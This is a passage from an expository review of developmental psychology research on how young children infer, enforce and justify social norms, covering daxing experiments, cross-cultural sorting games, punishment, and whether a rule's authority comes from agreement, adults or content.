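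There were 64 children, 16 in each combination. The table gives the number who protested in at least one of the four tasks.

| | Adult addresses the child | Adult ignores the child |
|---|---|---|
| Adult seems to know the objects | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Adult seems to invent the action | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Whether children were addressed did not affect how often they protested, but the adult's confidence had a large effect. Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when he seemed to know the objects and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. These totals include commands, pointing at the object Max had failed to use, and telling on him, so they measure protest in the looser sense.

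Children also copied the confident adult more often, so they may have protested more simply because Max did something different from what they had done themselves. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked separately at the tasks in which a child had fully copied the adult. The children still protested in 70 per cent of these when the adult had been confident, compared with 42 per cent when he had been improvising. Children who had not copied the adult at all almost never protested, so what a child had done herself did matter, but it does not account for the effect of the adult's confidence.

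About half the children protested at least once even when the adult had clearly seemed to be making things up. Schmidt and colleagues thought that Max's mistakes in the warm-up might have made children more watchful. They also suggested that young children may be "promiscuous normativists", who assume that norms govern what adults do unless something indicates otherwise.

Some of the same researchers pursued this suggestion in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). According to Schmidt and Rakoczy's review, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as using a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell forward a little. The children copied the action and protested when someone else later did something different with the junk. They did not infer a norm when the stranger had marked the action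 as an accident.

No norm about snail shells exists, so these children were wrong. Their mistake is still informative because, as with daxing, they had no earlier training in the rule. Inferring norms so readily would also help a newcomer. Most of what adults do confidently with forks, doors and pencils is how people in that community do it, and a child who waited for an explicit rule each time would learn slowly.

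Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that children can infer a norm without being taught, but hold it more firmly when an adult has deliberately demonstrated the action for them.

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* also concludes, probably too strongly, that children think the norms they infer apply to everyone equally. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) had puppets from a child's own group and from another group break norms in front of three-year-olds. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy's review, such studies indicate that preschoolers apply moral norms equally to insiders and outsiders but apply conventional norms to the two groups differently. An adult would do much the same, objecting to a foreign visitor who hits someone but not to one who bows when others shake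 hands.

### Children in eight societies

Nearly all the early research on children's enforcement of conventional norms involved middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, studied 376 children aged five to eight from three cities (Leipzig in Germany, Pune in India and La Plata in Argentina) and five rural communities (the Haiǁom of Namibia, the Kikuyu and Samburu of Kenya, the Quechua of Bolivia and the Wichí of Argentina). Pilot work at some of the rural sites had shown that younger children were often too shy to take part.

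This study used child players instead of a puppet. The children learned to sort red and blue blocks, some round and some square, onto two sticks. Half learned from a video to sort by colour and half to sort by shape, and the speaker in each video presented the rule as the way to play the game. Later, one child watched another child who had learned the same rule play the game. The observer then watched a new player who had learned the other rule and so seemed to be getting it wrong. Neither of them knew that they had learned different rules.

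Observers intervened an estimated 3.55 times as often when the player followed the conflicting rule (95 per cent interval 2.32 to 5.39). They objected aloud, pointed, shook their heads and moved blocks themselves. The estimated rate was higher under the conflicting rule in every society, though in Leipzig the ranges for the two conditions overlapped.

Haiǁom children intervened the most and Leipzig children the least, with the other six groups at similar levels in between. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected city children to enforce the rule most and the Haiǁom to enforce it least or not at all. The Haiǁom were nomadic hunter-gatherers until recently, and researchers have described communities of this kind as egalitarian and tolerant of children who don't comply. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that the game may have resembled the play of Haiǁom children, who spend much of their time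 together without adults and are often rough with one another. They also cite a survey in which German adults thought it less appropriate to confront a norm-breaker than Indian and Argentinian adults did. Much of the evidence about early protest nevertheless comes from German children.

Only 20 of the 188 players changed to the observer's way of sorting. These players had faced an average of 22.3 interventions, compared with 8.8 for the rest, and each additional intervention was associated with an increase of about 15 per cent in the likelihood of a change. The researchers did not control how often observers intervened, so persistent observers may also have been more persuasive in other ways. Players who had learned their own rule properly had some reason to keep to it, and may have thought the observer was mistaken.

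### Commands and rule talk

The children also differed in how they objected. Across the whole sample, the observing children used commands, such as "no" or "don't do it", about 2.4 times as often as they referred to the rule or used words such as "should". Commands were clearly more common in all five small-scale societies, whereas children in the three cities used both kinds of protest about equally.

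The strict criterion in the daxing experiments counted only objections in the language of rules. By that criterion, a Samburu seven-year-old who tells a friend "no, don't do it" has shown no more understanding than a toddler who wants the block somewhere else. But she is unlikely to understand less about rules than a three-year-old in Germany who says that it does not go like this. Kanngiesser and colleagues offer two more plausible explanations for why a child with a rule in mind might express it as a command. Children playing with a peer may assume that both already know the rule and so not need to cite it, and cultures may differ in how much they value explaining and justifying oneself.

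In *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, Tomasello (2025) says that children come to understand norms as norms between the ages of three and five, when they begin to enforce them and even use words such as "should", "must" and "ought to". He also thinks that children in all cultures are born with the same basic norm psychology. If he is right, using these words can be a sign that a child understands norms, but a child can understand norms without them.

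Young children may say "must" when they protest without understanding obligation. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Cecilia Heyes proposes that toddlers may learn "No!" and "must" as "pushy words", which they use because these words tend to change what other people do.

When children object is therefore more informative than which words they choose, provided that the behaviour they see stays the same and only its status under the rule changes. Two-year-olds' commands in the building version of daxing are fairly good evidence that they were responding to the rule, because Max did the same thing in both conditions and the children objected more when it broke a rule. In the sorting game, the player's behaviour also changed. An observer who had grown used to sorting by colour, or had come to like it, could also have called out "no" when someone sorted by shape. The video makes this less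 likely because it presented the rule as a fact about the game and not as the speaker's preference, but it doesn't rule it out. The study of eight societies is strong evidence that children in very different places correct one another, but weaker evidence about what they are thinking when they do.

### From protest to punishment

A child who tells Max how daxing goes wants him to do it properly, and Max loses nothing by listening. Punishment, by contrast, makes the offender worse off. It is called third-party punishment when the offence did not affect the punisher, and costly punishment when the punisher has to give something up to inflict it. Economists and evolutionary theorists have been especially interested in costly punishment, because someone who gives something up to punish a stranger's offence gets no obvious benefit.

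Four-year-olds will act out third-party punishment in play. Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, told 32 Swedish children stories in which one child doll attacked another without provocation. An adult doll then took away sweets and television, sometimes from the attacker and sometimes, unjustly, from the victim. When it was the children's turn to decide what the adult doll did, half of them punished or scolded one of the dolls at least once.

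After a story in which the adult had punished the attacker, children punished or scolded the attacker in 34 per cent of the retellings and never the victim. After a story with an unjust punishment, they still punished or scolded the attacker more often (22 per cent of retellings) than the victim (14 per cent). Several children changed the ending, even though four-year-olds readily imitate. But they did not seem keen on punishing. When offered a choice between playing the adult who had punished and one who had done nothing, they chose the punisher less than half the time, even when the punishment was just.

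The experiment shows whom four-year-olds think it is appropriate to punish, but much less about what they would do to a real person, because dolls feel nothing and the children gave nothing up. Kenward and Östh had designed two studies in which children would believe they were really punishing someone, but the regional ethics board rejected both.

Estimates of when children begin costly punishment, which requires a sacrifice from the punisher, vary widely. According to The Sector's *For three year olds, morality is not just about the self*, a team at New York University led by Daniel Yudkin found that children as young as three would punish moral transgressions in this way. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a study of six societies in which children's costly punishment of selfish sharing increased through middle childhood and became reliable in four of the societies only by age nine or ten.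 These results are compatible because some three-year-olds may make such a sacrifice in one situation long before most children in a community do so consistently in another. The studies also involved different offences.

Having to give something up in order to punish probably accounts for part of the delay. Kanngiesser and colleagues note that German and North American children punish on behalf of others at a younger age when they lose little or nothing by doing so. A six-year-old who keeps her sweets instead of giving them up to punish someone for sharing unfairly may still know that the sharing was unfair.

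## Whether protest shows a grasp of norms

A three-year-old might object to Max's mistake without grasping that he broke a norm. Researchers who take protest as evidence that children understand norms, among them Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Children object to an act when it is a mistake, and object much less to the same act when it isn't.
2. Disliking the act, or being surprised by it, would not make them respond differently in the two cases.
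3. So the children who object grasp the norm that makes the act a mistake.

The same-act comparisons are fairly good evidence that children don't protest only because they dislike the act, so most of the dispute is about whether surprise explains the protest. Schmidt and Rakoczy compare an ordinary expectation to a weather forecast, since people don't try to correct the weather when a forecast is wrong.

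### What children object to

Children protest more often at mistakes than in the comparison conditions, but they sometimes protest in those conditions too, occasionally in the language of rules. They also protest at mistakes that break no social rule, such as using a bad tool. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment by Kenward in which three- to five-year-olds objected more when a puppet polished a jewel with a black marker than when it sorted jewels incorrectly by colour. An objection therefore shows that a child thinks something has gone wrong, but not what kind of mistake she thinks it is.

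Brandl and colleagues also ran their own experiment to see whether children would object to a clear breach of a rule they already knew. An experimenter used toy figures to act out a story for 37 children aged three to five. In the story, a father explained the traffic lights to his children, and one of them later said she would cross the road. When she crossed at green, nobody protested. When she crossed at red, only five children said anything, and only one of them used the language of rules. In a third version, the light was green, but the figure turned round and crossed the yard instead of the road. Fifteen children spoke up, six of them in words such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!"

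Nearly all the children had answered questions about the traffic rule correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain their silence. The story format doesn't explain it either. Brandl and colleagues then acted out daxing with miniature figures for 32 other children, and 15 of them protested in the language of rules, about the same rate as in the original experiment. This replication by critics of the method is useful but partial. They staged the mistake but left out the comparison in which the same act is allowed, so they could not test the difference in protest on which the argument depends.

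The children's silence at the red light proves little, since they may be used to seeing people cross at red. The fifteen who spoke up are more of a problem, because they said "wrong" and "have to" about someone who had broken no traffic or game rule and had only failed to do what she said she would.

### Mismatch, inability and disobedience

Max also fails to do what he says, so a child who protests may be reacting to the mismatch between his words and his act. Even 16-month-olds correct adults who call a common object by the wrong name. Brandl and colleagues suggest that the child may instead think that Max can't dax and needs help, or that he is disobeying the adult who introduced the game.

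They judged which of these explanations each published experiment leaves open. The table gives their verdicts on five experiments, including two that involve a victim or an owner. In one, by Vaish and colleagues (2011), a puppet tore up either another puppet's drawing or a blank sheet of paper, and three-year-olds protested more over the drawing. In the other, by Rossano and colleagues (2011), a puppet violated property rights.

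| What the puppet did wrong | Mismatch possible? | Disobedience possible? | Inability possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it would dax, then tipped the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used an object in the ordinary way at the game's location | No | Yes | Yes |
| Departed from an action shown without rule language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Violated property rights | No | No | No |
| Tore up another puppet's drawing | No | No | No |

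Brandl and colleagues offer these judgments as suggestions, and some are debatable. Still, no experiment in their survey on a purely conventional rule excludes all three explanations. The two experiments that do exclude them concern harm and ownership, where a child might protest because she feels sorry for the victim.

The objection that children are only reacting to a mismatch between what the puppet says and what it does is the easiest to answer. Three-year-olds protested when the puppet acted at the game's location, and also after watching a confident adult, even though the puppet hadn't said it would do anything different.

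The evidence on inability is less clear. Tuncgenc and colleagues (2013) tied a puppet's hands together, so that it tried to pick up the stick, complained that it couldn't, tipped the board and declared that it had daxed. Turkish two- and three-year-olds helped this puppet more than one that simply did the wrong thing, but they made no fewer normative protests. Children can apparently say "It doesn't go like this" as advice. Schmidt and colleagues (2012) had argued against reading protest as help, because children were stricter with their own group in games but not in practical tasks, where help is most obviously useful. But even a child who is only helping must see that Max is failing to do something, so her protest would still involve a standard of some kind, though not a reproach.

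It is harder to rule out that children are protesting against disobedience, because an adult has usually shown them what to do. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing procedure, many children first looked to the experimenter and stepped in only after she ignored them, so they may have been acting on her behalf. *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far against this explanation. The study asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy, and a new puppet then played with it differently. Five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented and used their way of playing entirely alone as when they had done both with others. Three-year-olds also defended their own rules, though less often. The adult had asked for a way to play but hadn't prescribed one,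 so these children can't have been objecting to disobedience to her.

An adult's presence may still make children stricter. Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, reports that children in after-school care, some as old as nine, bend the rules of a game to suit the players when they play by themselves, but let an adult who joins in take the initiative.

Each rival explanation fails to account for at least one experiment, so a critic who wants to explain protest without norms needs different explanations for different experiments. This is a fairly modest reason to prefer the single explanation that children are defending a way of doing things, because no experiment on a conventional rule has yet excluded all the rivals at once.

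### Is the rule for daxing a norm at all?

The philosopher Ingar Brinck raises a different objection in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules* (2015). Brinck accepts that three-year-olds understand what counts as daxing, but denies that this means they understand a social norm. Constitutive rules don't require anyone to act. Those of football, for example, define what counts as a goal without obliging any player to score.

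Brinck supports this with the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between misfires and abuses. Suppose a man gets a job as a schoolteacher with a forged diploma. He was never a qualified teacher, so the appointment misfired. A qualified teacher who hits the children abuses his position and deserves punishment, but he is still a teacher. In football, a player who announces that he will score and then sits down behind the ball hasn't scored, and his teammates would explain the game to him. If he instead shoves the goalkeeper to the ground and kicks the ball in, they would tell him off.

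On Brinck's view, Max resembles the player who sits down. He is doing something other than daxing, rather than daxing badly, and the children are telling him so. Brinck notes that in the recordings the children first offer to show Max how to dax, and become angry only when he keeps ignoring them. Brinck suggests testing for norms by having the puppet push the block correctly but play in a way that frightens or hurts the other players.

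Brinck also cites an experiment by Köymen and colleagues (2014), in which pairs of children had learned conflicting rules for a sorting task. Three-year-olds said things like "It works like this", while older children more often said "You must do it like this". This is weak support, because children's wording was a poor guide to their understanding in the study of eight societies. Brinck also relies on Searle's 1969 remark that there is no penalty for breaking the rule that baseball is played with nine men on a side, but Searle later called all rules normative.

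If a norm is any standard that an act can meet or fail to meet, Brinck's objection is mostly about the word "norm", because a child who tells Max that he isn't daxing is applying such a standard to him. The objection is much stronger against the claim that these protests show a sense of obligation, because nothing in the daxing experiments suggests that children think Max owes it to anybody to dax properly.

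Brandl and colleagues adopt a demanding standard from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, under which a rule is a social norm only if people believe that others expect them to follow it. A child who says "This is wrong" may be annoyed that something unexpected happened, without thinking about what people expect of one another. Brandl and colleagues admit that this standard may be too demanding for a three-year-old, and that no neutral definition will settle the matter. They suggest looking for signs of understanding that come before any protest. In their example, a girl whose bedtime is eight o'clock looks at the clock when her mother comes to turn off the light. The glance shows that she connects the clock with the light, but she could have learned that connection just from the light regularly going off at eight.

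### An explanation from familiarity and reward

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes explains early protest by processes that people share with many other animals, without assuming that the child holds any standard.

A child could protest without thinking of a rule. If she has just watched an adult push the block with the bat, the action is familiar, and people and animals tend to like what is familiar. She also associates copying adults with smiles and approval, so seeing someone repeat the action has become pleasant in itself. When Max tips the board instead, her prediction fails, which is usually unpleasant, and she doesn't get the good feeling she expected. She becomes unfriendly towards Max and tries to get the familiar action back. In the past, saying "no" and "must" has changed what people do, so she says them now, and she will do so more readily next time if an adult looks pleased.

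The prediction for the same-act comparisons depends on what counts as familiar. If only the familiarity of building mattered in the building version of daxing, children should have protested equally whether Max had said he would dax or build, and they did not. But Heyes says these processes register how often and how recently a child has seen an act under similar circumstances. The word "dax" is one of these circumstances. The child has seen people roll the die and fill the holes after saying it, so building is surprising after "dax" but not after "build". A location can serve as a cue in the same way.

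So Heyes's explanation fits the comparisons that seemed to rule out surprise. They rule out only surprise at the act taken by itself. An animal that had learned what usually follows a signal would also be surprised in one condition and not in the other, so the support for the second premise is weaker than it looks.

The experiment with the confident and the puzzled adult is harder for Heyes to explain. The children had seen the same action equally recently in both cases, but they protested about twice as often after the confident adult. Heyes can reply that children have been rewarded for copying adults who act without hesitation. This is reasonable, but it explains the difference by a history of reward that nobody has measured, rather than by familiarity.

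Heyes also makes a good point against the richer reading. The children had seen one person do something once, and nobody had said it was usual or right, so they had almost no evidence that there was a norm to enforce. Wolf and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. Children protested at much the same rate whether the experimenter had asked them to create a game with rules or just to come up with a way to play. Perhaps they assume that any way of playing is a rule, or they dislike departures from what they are used to.

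Heyes proposes two experiments to decide the matter. The first would make the correct and incorrect actions equally familiar, which should reduce protest if she is right. The second would reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. She predicts that they would then protest when the puppet copies the adult. This test is less decisive than she suggests, because a child whom adults praise for doing the opposite may reasonably conclude that this is the rule of the game. The first experiment is cleaner. A child could watch people tip the board as often as they push the block, while learning that only pushing is daxing.

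### From common to right

Surprise and a grasp of norms may be less separate in children than the argument from protest implies by treating them as alternatives. In one experiment that Heyes describes, children aged 4 to 13 learned that a certain kind of music was common in a group. Although nobody had mentioned a rule, they disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that "that's not allowed".

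Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, call this a descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency, which means inferring how a group's members should be from how the group is. In three preregistered studies with 303 participants (children aged four to nine, and adults), they examined whether people think an individual ought to believe what the rest of the group believes.

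In *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) examined how far children judge what people should do by what people commonly do. In two preregistered studies, they told 234 American children aged six to nine that a behaviour was common or uncommon and asked, among other things, whether people should do it and how wrong it was. Hearing that a behaviour was common affected the children's ratings more than hearing that it was uncommon, except when the behaviour was a personal preference. In the second study, the researchers asked for each child's opinion before and after saying how common the behaviour was. Contrary to their prediction, the children did not consistently change their minds.

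The exception for preferences matters for Heyes because an unusual taste should feel as unfamiliar as an unusual way of greeting people. If familiarity were all that counted, children should have treated the two alike. By six, at least, they seem to consider what kind of behaviour it is before judging it by how common it is. Children did disapprove of the unusual listener, even though music is a matter of taste, but that taste belonged to a group and they may have seen it as one of the group's customs.

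Adults also infer what is right from what is common. Heyes describes an experiment in which adults learned about a fictional hunting tool, the "stagnar", and formed an idea of a normal stagnar that blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths that worked best. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, found that adults adjusted their views of what is right after learning what is common, generally more for fairness and conventions than for harm and preferences. Nobody concludes that these adults have no grasp of norms. A three-year-old who corrects Max may likewise be surprised first and then infer, on thin evidence, that he has done something one shouldn't do. Her surprise would then be the source of the norm she applies, so explaining her protest by surprise would not show that she has no norm in mind.

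### Puppets and real wrongdoers

Most of the wrongdoers in this research are puppets, which could distort the results in either direction. A child may treat correcting a puppet as part of the fun. Unlike a normal playmate, the puppet also carries on as if the child had said nothing. Brinck thinks this rudeness, rather than the broken rule, accounts for much of the children's anger. Like Max's practice mistakes, these features probably inflate the total amount of protest, not the difference between conditions.

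In another well-known puppet experiment, six- and ten-month-old babies seemed to prefer a character who helped another over one who got in its way. *Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025) describes a failed replication that calls this result into question. The failure doesn't apply to the daxing studies, where the children are older and say what they object to, but it is a reason for caution about tracing their protests back to a moral sense in infancy.

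In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, Kim, Decety and colleagues (2021) used a real adult instead. Each child, aged three to six, was drawing with a research assistant in Sydney when a stranger came in to wait. The assistant asked them both to be careful with a library book she had to return the next day, and left the room. The stranger then deliberately damaged the book.

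Of 46 children, 16 openly protested. Eight of them only hinted at disapproval, for example by asking the stranger why she was doing that, three repeated the rule, and five said outright that it was wrong. The other 30 kept quiet, although 17 of them looked uneasy or angry. When the assistant came back, 26 children told her what had happened, including 12 who had said nothing to the stranger. A child's silence in front of an adult is therefore poor evidence that the child saw nothing wrong.

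The study shows that children protest not only against puppets, but it is weaker evidence that their protest reflects a grasp of norms. Kim and colleagues had no comparison in which damaging the book was allowed, and the assistant had said beforehand how the book should be treated, so some children may have been upholding her instructions. The rule also concerned damage to someone else's property, so the study is a poor guide to how children would treat an adult who daxed wrongly.

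Kim and colleagues also recorded the children's brain activity while they watched cartoon characters help or harm each other. Children who had not protested showed a weaker early response to harm than to help, about a fifth of a second after the picture appeared. The protesters, of whom only 15 had usable recordings, showed no such difference. A later response, which the researchers associate with more deliberate evaluation, did not predict protest once they took the early one into account. They conclude that protest stems from a rapid evaluation of norm violations. Heyes cites the same result as evidence for processes that involve no rules. The timing is consistent with both interpretations, because a child could react that quickly to something she has learned to see as wrong or to something she merely finds unpleasant.

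## Where a rule gets its authority for a child

A three-year-old who corrects a puppet for breaking a rule treats the rule as binding on the puppet, but her protest doesn't show why she thinks it is binding. A rule's authority could come from an adult's say-so, from agreement among the people it binds, or from its content. If the rule is that blocks go in the box by the window, she might think it binds everyone because the teacher said so, because the children agreed on it, or because someone could trip over a block on the floor.

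If a rule's authority comes from the teacher, the teacher can lift it. If it comes from the children's agreement, they can change it together, and a child who never agreed may be exempt. If it comes from what the rule requires, such as not leaving blocks where people walk, nobody's permission makes it all right to break it. Researchers have therefore varied who made a rule, who accepted it and what it required, and watched whether children still enforced it.

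### From adult authority to mutual agreement

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic account in 1932, after watching children play marbles, a game they pass on to one another without adults, and asking them about the rules. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2014) summarises his findings. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren took the rules to be part of external reality, "sacred and untouchable", and thought a change would be wrong even if everyone accepted it. Children let players change a rule by common agreement only from about the age of ten. Piaget saw this as a move from rules that authorities hand down to rules that equals make for themselves.

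Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana later found, in interviews like the one about hitting and pyjamas, that much younger children, aged three and four, also judged moral violations to be more serious than conventional ones. Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello (2017) add, in *Children’s Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules*, that preschoolers accept a change to a conventional rule only if a legitimate authority permits it.

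These findings conflict with Piaget's less than they seem to. Göckeritz and colleagues suggest that Piaget's children doubted their own power to change their elders' rules, while Turiel's children believed that adults could change adult rules. The same child could hold both views. She would then think conventional rules rest on authority, much as Piaget supposed, but make an exception for moral ones.

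Deference to adults doesn't fully explain why young children follow conventional rules. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. After each child chose the items she liked, someone recommended different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal favourite. Children gave up their own choice more often for a convention than for a favourite, whether the speaker was an adult or another child.

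### Rules that children invent

Most of the rules in this research still came from an adult or an older child. Göckeritz and colleagues wanted to see what children would do with rules of their own, so they gave groups of three five-year-olds a marble run about four metres long. Marbles reached a bucket only if a child was working at each of three points along the run, and the children earned a prize by collecting enough of them. The experimenter explained the goal, pretended not to know how the run worked and left the room. Six groups played for two days. On the third day, each of these 18 experienced children played with two newcomers.

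Göckeritz and colleagues analysed 9,614 remarks, only 734 of which used words such as "must" or "right". Such remarks were most common when the children first encountered the marble run and again when the newcomers arrived. Children hardly ever made general statements, such as "Marbles always go here", until the experienced players had newcomers to teach.

Some of these remarks may have been about how the machine worked. A child who says that the marbles must go in the bucket could just be explaining how to win. A rule that one group of boys invented is harder to explain this way. They decided that any marble that missed the bucket had to go back to the start, although this risked losing it and they had already seen that such marbles counted towards the prize. All three boys taught the rule to their newcomers. In another group, a girl proposed waiting until four marbles had landed before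 emptying the bucket, but her teammates refused and she didn't pass the rule on. These are only anecdotes, but in both, a proposal became a rule only if the others went along with it.

Hardecker and colleagues, without using the machine, had groups of three children invent a game with ropes, blocks and marbles. An adult then taught each game to another group as if it already existed. When a puppet later broke a rule, 35 per cent of the five-year-olds who had invented the game and 36 per cent of those who had been taught it protested in the language of rules.

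Children who had invented the rules were more open to changing them than children who had been taught them. On a scale from −2 (no changes allowed) to 2 (changes allowed), the inventors averaged 1.28 and the taught children 0.29. When the puppet asked whether other children could decide to play differently, 86 per cent of the inventors gave an unqualified yes, compared with 46 per cent of the taught children. So five-year-olds can see a rule as both binding and changeable, about five years earlier than Piaget thought.

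Seven-year-olds treated games they had invented the same way as games they had been taught, and they allowed fewer changes to their own games than younger children who had invented games did. Hardecker and colleagues think the older children better understood that an agreement commits the people who make it. The children may also have considered whether a change would make it a different game. Of the seven-year-olds who invented games, 83 per cent let a puppet add a pointless tap, but 45 per cent refused outright to let it change the game's goal.

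### Who has to agree

*Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that agreement matters. A three-year-old sat with four puppets, one of which proposed a game in which, for example, a toy ladybug may sleep in one box but not in an otherwise identical box of another colour. Two other puppets agreed, and the child could agree too. The fourth puppet responded in one of four ways, then put the ladybug in the forbidden box. Each of the 64 children did four such tasks and saw the same type of response in all of them.

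| What the rule-breaking puppet had done earlier | Average number of tasks, out of four, with explicit rule protest |
|---|---|
| Agreed to the rule | 0.94 |
| Insisted on the other box | 0.13 |
| Slept while the others settled the rule | 0.19 |
| Said it was not taking part in this game | 0.19 |

Nobody needed the rule to win anything, and no adult had set it while speaking as herself. The children mostly held the puppet to the rule only if it had accepted it, as we would expect if agreement gives the rule its force. But only the puppet that had agreed contradicted its own words, so the children could have been reacting to that contradiction.

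A second experiment counts somewhat against that explanation. Eight puppets favoured one box and a single puppet insisted on the other, so if the child agreed with the eight, nine of the ten players were in favour. When one of the eight then broke the rule, contradicting itself as before, children protested explicitly in an average of only 0.44 tasks. They never did so when the dissenter broke it. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that for three-year-olds a single objection prevents a rule from coming into force for anyone. But with only 16 children in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between 0.44 and zero. Children may instead have thought that the rule bound only those who had accepted it.

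Dissent also matters when nobody has proposed a rule. Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan (2023), in *Is the majority always right?*, showed 180 four- and five-year-olds videos of other children dropping balls into coloured tubes. When three children had all used the same tube, 78 per cent of the viewers chose it too. When the video also included a child who used a different tube, only 38 per cent followed the majority and 48 per cent copied the dissenter. Only 23 per cent protested at all when puppets used the wrong tube. The experimenter had promised a surprise if everyone chose the correct colour, so the children who protested may have been trying to win it.

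### An agreement to be selfish

If a rule's authority came only from agreement, children should enforce a bad agreement as readily as a good one. Friedrich and Schmidt (2021), in *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial, but not selfish, sharing norms*, tested this with 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds. The child and two puppets each received four stickers and saw photographs of children who would be sad to get none. One puppet proposed either that everyone give away two stickers or that everyone keep all four. The other puppet, Hans, agreed and then followed the rule or broke it.

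Nine of the 24 five-year-olds (37.5 per cent) protested when Hans broke the sharing rule by keeping everything, and five (21 per cent) protested when he broke the selfish rule by giving two stickers away. Only the first result is statistically significant, and the study's title reflects this. But the second narrowly missed significance, and there was no reliable difference between the two rules. The five-year-olds rejected selfish proposals more often than sharing ones, so the content of a rule clearly affected whether they wanted it, but it is less certain that it affected how they enforced it. Three-year-olds protested too rarely for the study to show much about how they enforced either rule.

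Another comparison in the same data supports the view that a rule's authority comes from agreement. When the group had settled on the selfish rule, Hans also kept all his stickers, and no child protested. The photographed child got none in either case, so the harm was the same, but Hans had broken the rule only when the rule was to share. The five-year-olds mostly followed the selfish rule too. After Hans had followed it, 19 of the 24 gave nothing away, whereas 21 shared equally after he had followed the sharing rule. However, the agreement was a little one-sided, because the proposing puppet went ahead even if the child kept objecting.

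### Rules that a child makes alone

Tomasello takes children's invention of games as a sign that they understand rules get their force from agreement as well as from adult authority. But in most of these studies the children invented their rules in groups, so the rules were both invented and agreed on. Wolf and colleagues separated invention from agreement in the study in which three- and five-year-olds defended their own ways of playing with a toy against a newly arrived puppet.

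Each five-year-old came up with a way to play while puppet playmates were present. In one condition, the child worked it out with the puppets and then played with them. In two "trendsetter" conditions, the child came up with it alone, and the puppets then joined in. In the solo condition, the child came up with it alone and played alone.

Five-year-olds protested at similar rates in all four conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rules get their authority from agreement, because nobody had agreed to the solo child's way of playing. On that view, the newcomer was free to play differently, and the solo child should have protested much less than children who had made a rule together.

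It is also hard to reconcile with the ladybug game, in which three-year-olds seldom corrected a puppet that had slept through the agreement, since the newcomer hadn't helped to make the rule either. One possible explanation is that the ladybug game made the choice between two boxes obvious, and the child heard the others ask for her consent. A child who has found a way to play with a toy may not think it needs consent.

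Someone who thinks a rule gets its authority from agreement could reply that the puppets watched the solo child devise her way of playing, presumably without objecting, and that she may have taken their silence for consent. Göckeritz and colleagues also count the boys' silence as agreement to the rule about stray marbles. Researchers could easily test this reply by having children invent a way to play in an empty room.

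Another reply is that protest is the wrong measure. Since three-year-olds infer a rule from a single confident action by an adult, they may treat almost any deliberate way of doing something as the right way. Protest would then show that a child believes there is a rule, but not where she thinks it came from. Agreement might instead affect who can change the rule, and Hardecker and colleagues did find a difference on this point between invented and taught games. If so, a child who invented a game alone should think she can change it whenever she likes, while a child who invented one with friends should think she has to ask them. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction yet, and doing so would be a better test of agreement than counting protests.

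A more philosophical defence is that the agreement need not have happened. *How to Build a Normative Creature* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2025) argues that norms have special force because they are what "we" can justify to one another, and that people treat them as objective. A child alone with a toy could then think that anybody would accept her way of playing. This would explain the protests, but if agreement can be wholly imaginary, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. This account also seems to attribute a lot to a five-year-old who may think only that this is how the toy works.

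Wolf and colleagues found that five-year-olds will enforce a rule that nobody else has explicitly accepted. Agreement may still matter, since the ladybug game suggests that open disagreement can stop three-year-olds from enforcing a rule.

### Whether a teacher can make it all right

If moral rules get their force from their content, a teacher's permission should affect conventional rules but not moral ones. Yucel, Brence and Vaish tested this in *No Fair!* (2026), while studying how four-year-olds classify unfairness relative to moral and conventional violations. They showed 62 American children videos of moral violations such as hitting, conventional ones such as wearing pyjamas to school, and unfair ones in which one child took more chalk or other supplies than another.

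The children rated moral violations as worse than conventional ones, as Turiel would expect, but they rated unfairness only about as bad as the conventional violations. They also disagreed about where unfair acts belonged. Of the 62 children, 28 grouped them with the moral violations and 34 with the conventional ones.

Yucel and colleagues expected children to rate unfairness as worse when told that the children in the video had worked equally hard for the supplies. The ratings were almost identical, averaging 6.91 on a nine-point scale of badness when children knew about the equal effort and 6.89 when they did not. But in a companion study that DeJong (2026) describes in *Unfairness isn’t morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases*, four-year-olds judged unfairness to be as serious as a moral violation once they heard that the child who got less was sad. DeJong reports that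 adults did not change their ratings in the same way, whereas Yucel and colleagues say that earlier work found a shift in adults too.

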